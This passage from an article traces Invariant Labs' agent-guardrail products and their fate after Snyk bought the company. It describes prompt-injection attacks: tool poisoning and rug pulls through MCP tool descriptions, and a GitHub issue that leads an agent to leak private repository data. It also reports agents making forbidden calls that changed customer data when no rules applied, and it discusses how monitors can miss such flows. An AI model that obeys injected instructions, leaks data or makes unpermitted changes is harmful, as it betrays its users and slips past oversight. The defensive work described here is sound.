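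LeanGuard's heavy losses on DTap also came largely from the choice of policy. Sankar and colleagues let the agent read records but not change anything, so it could not complete tasks that required changes. The same policy cut the success rate of direct attacks, in which the malicious request comes through the user's side of the conversation, from 57.9% to 5.9%. For τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Sankar and colleagues wrote rules to match each business's own policies. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed customer data without these rules and none with them. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% with the rules, which was not a significant change.

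LeanGuard's success rate was 70.9% when it told the agent which rule it had broken and how to fix the problem, and 68.9% when it reported only that the call had not gone through. FORGE also explains its refusals, and it raised average success on τ²-bench's airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% because agents could correct their mistakes and try again. Developers who use Guardrails can give their agents similar feedback by passing on the message in Gateway's errors.

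## Whom were the products for, and what became of them under Snyk?

Invariant Labs first built tools for people who write agents, and later also for people who supervise agents written by others. In mid-2024, it presented Analyzer to developers as a "security scanner for LLM-based AI agents". It expected security professionals to find the rule language familiar too.

Around the end of 2024, Invariant Labs emphasized ordinary debugging more. It promised "robust and debuggable agent development" and recommended Explorer to developers looking for bottlenecks, anomalies and bugs.

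Invariant Labs put security first again with Guardrails in April 2025, describing it as a "transparent security layer" for "agent builders and security engineers". The documentation had one starting point for developers and another for security administrators, with no-code guides to help the administrators connect their organisation's agents to Gateway. Invariant also supplied ready-made rules and advertised that its software would suggest new ones when it detected harmful behaviour.

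The code was free, so any income had to come from hosted accounts and private deployments. How much Invariant earned from them is unknown. Snyk named no Invariant customers and gave no sales figures when it announced the purchase.

In a July 2025 post, Invariant Labs (2025) distinguished its approach from products that judge one message at a time, which it called "LLM firewalls" and considered useful but insufficient. LLM Guard, an open-source library that scans prompts and model replies, is one such product. It may find nothing wrong with a tool output or with the email the agent then sends, because the danger lies in the combination. Only Invariant's rules about sequences differ in this way, since a Guardrails rule that runs a classifier on a single message does the same job as these products.

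### How widely people used the tools

OpenHands, the open-source coding agent, built Invariant's software into its own program. Its undated documentation describes a security analyzer "based on Invariant" that accepts a policy from the user. It also describes two checks for agents that browse the web. One checks whether the user's latest request is appropriate for such an agent, and the other whether text the agent is about to enter on a web page is harmful. Both examine only the latest event, so they make little use of what set Invariant's rules apart. There are no figures for how many OpenHands users turned the analyzer on.

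GitHub users can bookmark a project with a star, so the number of stars roughly indicates interest, but not use. The table combines figures from Invariant Labs' GitHub page on 3 November 2025 with later ones from two indexes of open-source software, SourcePulse's *invariant* and Ecosyste.ms.

| Project | Stars, November 2025 | Last update listed then | Stars in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-scan | 1,235 | 3 November 2025 | 2,958 (August) |
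| Guardrails | 359 | 28 July 2025 | 413 (June) |
| Gateway | 52 | 17 July 2025 | no figure |
| Explorer | 40 | 20 October 2025 | no figure |
| Testing | 3 | 5 June 2025 | no figure |

MCP-scan, the company's scanner for MCP servers, had more than three times as many GitHub stars as Guardrails in 2025 and about seven times as many by mid-2026. Explorer attracted little attention on GitHub, though people who used only the hosted version had no particular reason to visit its repository.

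### MCP-scan and the disclosures of 2025

MCP-scan grew out of research on attacks through MCP servers. A server gives the agent a description of each tool, and the model reads the description to learn how to use the tool. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for the model in that description. In a "rug pull", the server changes a description after the user has approved the tool. Snyk (2025) credits Invariant with discovering and naming both attacks. MCP-scan collects the descriptions from the servers on a user's machine and checks them for hidden instructions.

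The disclosure that drew the most attention concerned GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents work with code repositories. An attacker posts an issue (a bug report or request) containing a prompt injection. An agent that reads the issue can then follow the injected instructions, fetch data from the user's private repositories and leak it. The attack does not require hidden instructions in the server's tool descriptions, so checking those descriptions would not reveal the problem.

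Invariant's May 2025 post about the flaw recommended a Guardrails rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, so an agent that has read an issue in a public repository cannot then open a private one. The rule needs no classifier, but it also blocks legitimate tasks that involve two repositories.

Snyk Labs (2025), Snyk's research arm, cited the GitHub flaw as evidence of Invariant's standing when it welcomed the company. Snyk Labs described the flaw as a way to execute malicious code, whereas Invariant's account describes a data leak.

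### The purchase

Snyk announced its purchase of Invariant Labs on 24 June 2025, about two months after Guardrails was released. SiliconANGLE reported that the price was undisclosed. Snyk wanted its AI Trust Platform to protect against agent threats, so that customers could get this protection from the same supplier as their ordinary software security. It also wanted Invariant's researchers for Snyk Labs, which it had launched shortly before.

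Accounts of the purchase differ on which product mattered most. Snyk's press release names only Guardrails, while SiliconANGLE calls Explorer the main offering and adds that Snyk was not buying the company solely for its staff. Snyk Labs listed Guardrails, Explorer, Gateway and MCP-scan. It thought Snyk's own code scanner would fit naturally into Guardrails, which already analysed the code that agents write. The team behind that scanner came from an earlier purchase, DeepCode, which, like Invariant, was an ETH spin-off.

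### From toxic flows to Agent Guard

Five weeks after the purchase, Invariant Labs, now "the research division of Snyk", released a preview of toxic flow analysis as part of MCP-scan. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool uses that could lead to a security violation. The analysis first graphs the sequences that an agent's tools make possible. It records how trustworthy and sensitive each tool's data is and whether the tool could send data to an outsider, then scores the dangerous sequences. The GitHub attack is a toxic flow because the agent can read text from strangers, read private code and publish what it has read.

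Unlike Guardrails, toxic flow analysis can warn users before the agent runs. Its warning means only that an attack is possible. An ordinary email assistant reads messages from strangers, has access to private ones and can send mail, so it would presumably trigger a warning even if nobody attacked it. Invariant gave no figures for false or missed warnings.

On 22 October 2025, Snyk launched Evo, a system of cooperating AI agents for securing AI software (Snyk, 2025). One of them, the MCP Scan Agent, was to monitor the MCP servers on developers' machines and enforce guardrails, using Snyk's MCP research. Another turned policies written in ordinary language into enforceable ones. Snyk argued that AI had made "traditional, rule-based security models ineffective". This seems to conflict with its purchase of a rule engine four months earlier, although Snyk probably meant older tools for predictable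 software.

Rules returned two months later in Agent Guard, which *From Code to Agents* (Huszcza, 2025) presented as an addition to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Agent Guard uses hooks, points where the editor lets another program inspect what the agent is doing. This lets it check shell commands before they run, without a proxy between the agent and its model. Huszcza describes an engine that combines "deterministic rules with custom ML detectors" and reconstructs the agent's full trace to find toxic flows. In one example, it blocks a command that tries to send user data over the network. Agent Guard can also remove a secret from a prompt and let the rest through, whereas Gateway blocked the whole request or reply.

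At first, only selected customers could use Agent Guard, which was still in private preview when Snyk (2026) launched its Agent Security product range on 23 March 2026. The range also included Agent Scan, the renamed MCP-scan, in a preview open to everyone.

In June 2026, Snyk (2026) announced Evo Agentic Development Security (ADS), which covers the tools that coding agents use, the actions they take and the code they produce. According to Snyk's *The New Security Control Point* (2026), ADS checks actions through hooks before and after each tool call, which let it compare the call with the user's request and with earlier actions in the session. Reading a sensitive file or making a network request may be legitimate, but the two together may indicate a leak. Invariant had used the same reasoning to justify its flow operator. Customers can set ADS to log or block an action. Snyk was also exploring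 gentler responses, such as giving the agent security advice or making it ask the user first.

This part was still in open preview in June, and Snyk's *What's new?* lists it as generally available in July. There is little evidence of how well it works. In a conference talk that summer, *Agentic Development Security*, Tanzer and Arpino (2026) acknowledged that it raised false alarms. Tanzer, a product director at Snyk, remembered about one in the previous month of personal use but gave no measured rate.

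Snyk's *Announcing Agentic Development Security (ADS)* (2026) reports what the company's scanner found in nearly 10,000 developer environments. About half were connected to MCP servers, and one in twelve of those had a serious security finding. The sample was not representative of developers, and Snyk's figures are not always consistent. This post puts the share of developers who ran at least two AI coding environments at 80%, while Snyk's press release of the same day puts it at 43%.

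### The position in late 2026

Snyk's documentation now uses the name Agent Behavior Governance for the part of ADS that controls actions. This appears to be Agent Guard renamed, because it does the same job and its uninstall option is still `--guard`. Snyk's *Agent Behavior Governance* lists four supported coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The only use case listed is governing MCP. The spreadsheet agent in Invariant's Slack example would therefore not be supported, whereas Gateway could handle many kinds of agent as long as their owners could redirect the model traffic.

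The product is aimed at companies that manage their employees' computers. Snyk's *Activation and deployment* covers installing it with Microsoft Intune and setting permissions on Macs with Jamf Pro, two systems for administering many devices at once. Each machine is limited to 5,000 hook calls a day, which is enough for 2,500 tool calls if each triggers one hook before it runs and one after. Snyk does not explain on that page whether actions beyond the limit go ahead unchecked. Snyk keeps the data for seven days, and customers cannot change this.

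It is not publicly known whether Agent Behavior Governance uses Invariant's rule language. Snyk mentions neither Guardrails nor its syntax in the product's documentation or in the 2025 and 2026 announcements of Agent Guard and ADS. The product's mix of rules and detectors, its attention to whole sessions and the term "toxic flow" suggest that Invariant's ideas influenced it. These similarities don't show that Snyk reused Invariant's code, and other companies offer products with a similar design. Endor Labs also uses hooks to control coding agents and supplies more than 50 ready-made policies. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* introduces an open-source toolkit that checks every MCP tool call against fixed policies.

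MCP-scan is the Invariant project that Snyk has most clearly continued. Ecosyste.ms lists `invariantlabs-ai/mcp-scan` as an earlier name of Snyk's Agent Scan repository. Developers made 426 of the repository's 595 commits, or recorded changes, in the year to August 2026, and Fischer and Beurer-Kellner are among its main all-time contributors. Agent Scan now also scans skills, which are packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. The code is still open, but Snyk accepts no outside contributions and requires a Snyk account to run scans. Security teams can run Agent Scan in the background on employees' machines and collect the results in Evo.

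Agent Scan no longer seems connected to Guardrails. Snyk lists commands for scanning and inspecting, but not the earlier `proxy` command that intercepted MCP traffic. The package's listed dependencies include neither `invariant-ai` nor Gateway. Snyk could still use Invariant's engine on its own servers, where part of the analysis runs.

Little work has been done on Guardrails since the purchase. Meshkore's *invariant* (2026) gives 12 January 2026 as the last date of activity, while SourcePulse puts the last commit around March. SourcePulse also counted no pull requests (proposed code changes) in the 30 days before its June entry. The repository may still receive an occasional fix, but these records don't suggest active development. LLM Guard's users got a clearer sign when its repository became read-only on 9 July 2026, as Ben reported in *LLM Guard Is Archived*. The latest known updates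 to Explorer and Gateway were in October and July 2025, respectively.

The status of the hosted Explorer is also uncertain. In December 2025, Invariant Labs' documentation still invited developers to sign up, but Snyk did not mention Explorer when it launched Agent Security or ADS. The hosted Gateway's address is part of Explorer's website, so shutting down the whole site would affect running agents as well as old records. Agents that still sent their model requests there would stop working until someone changed the address, and changing it back to the model provider's would remove the Guardrails checks.
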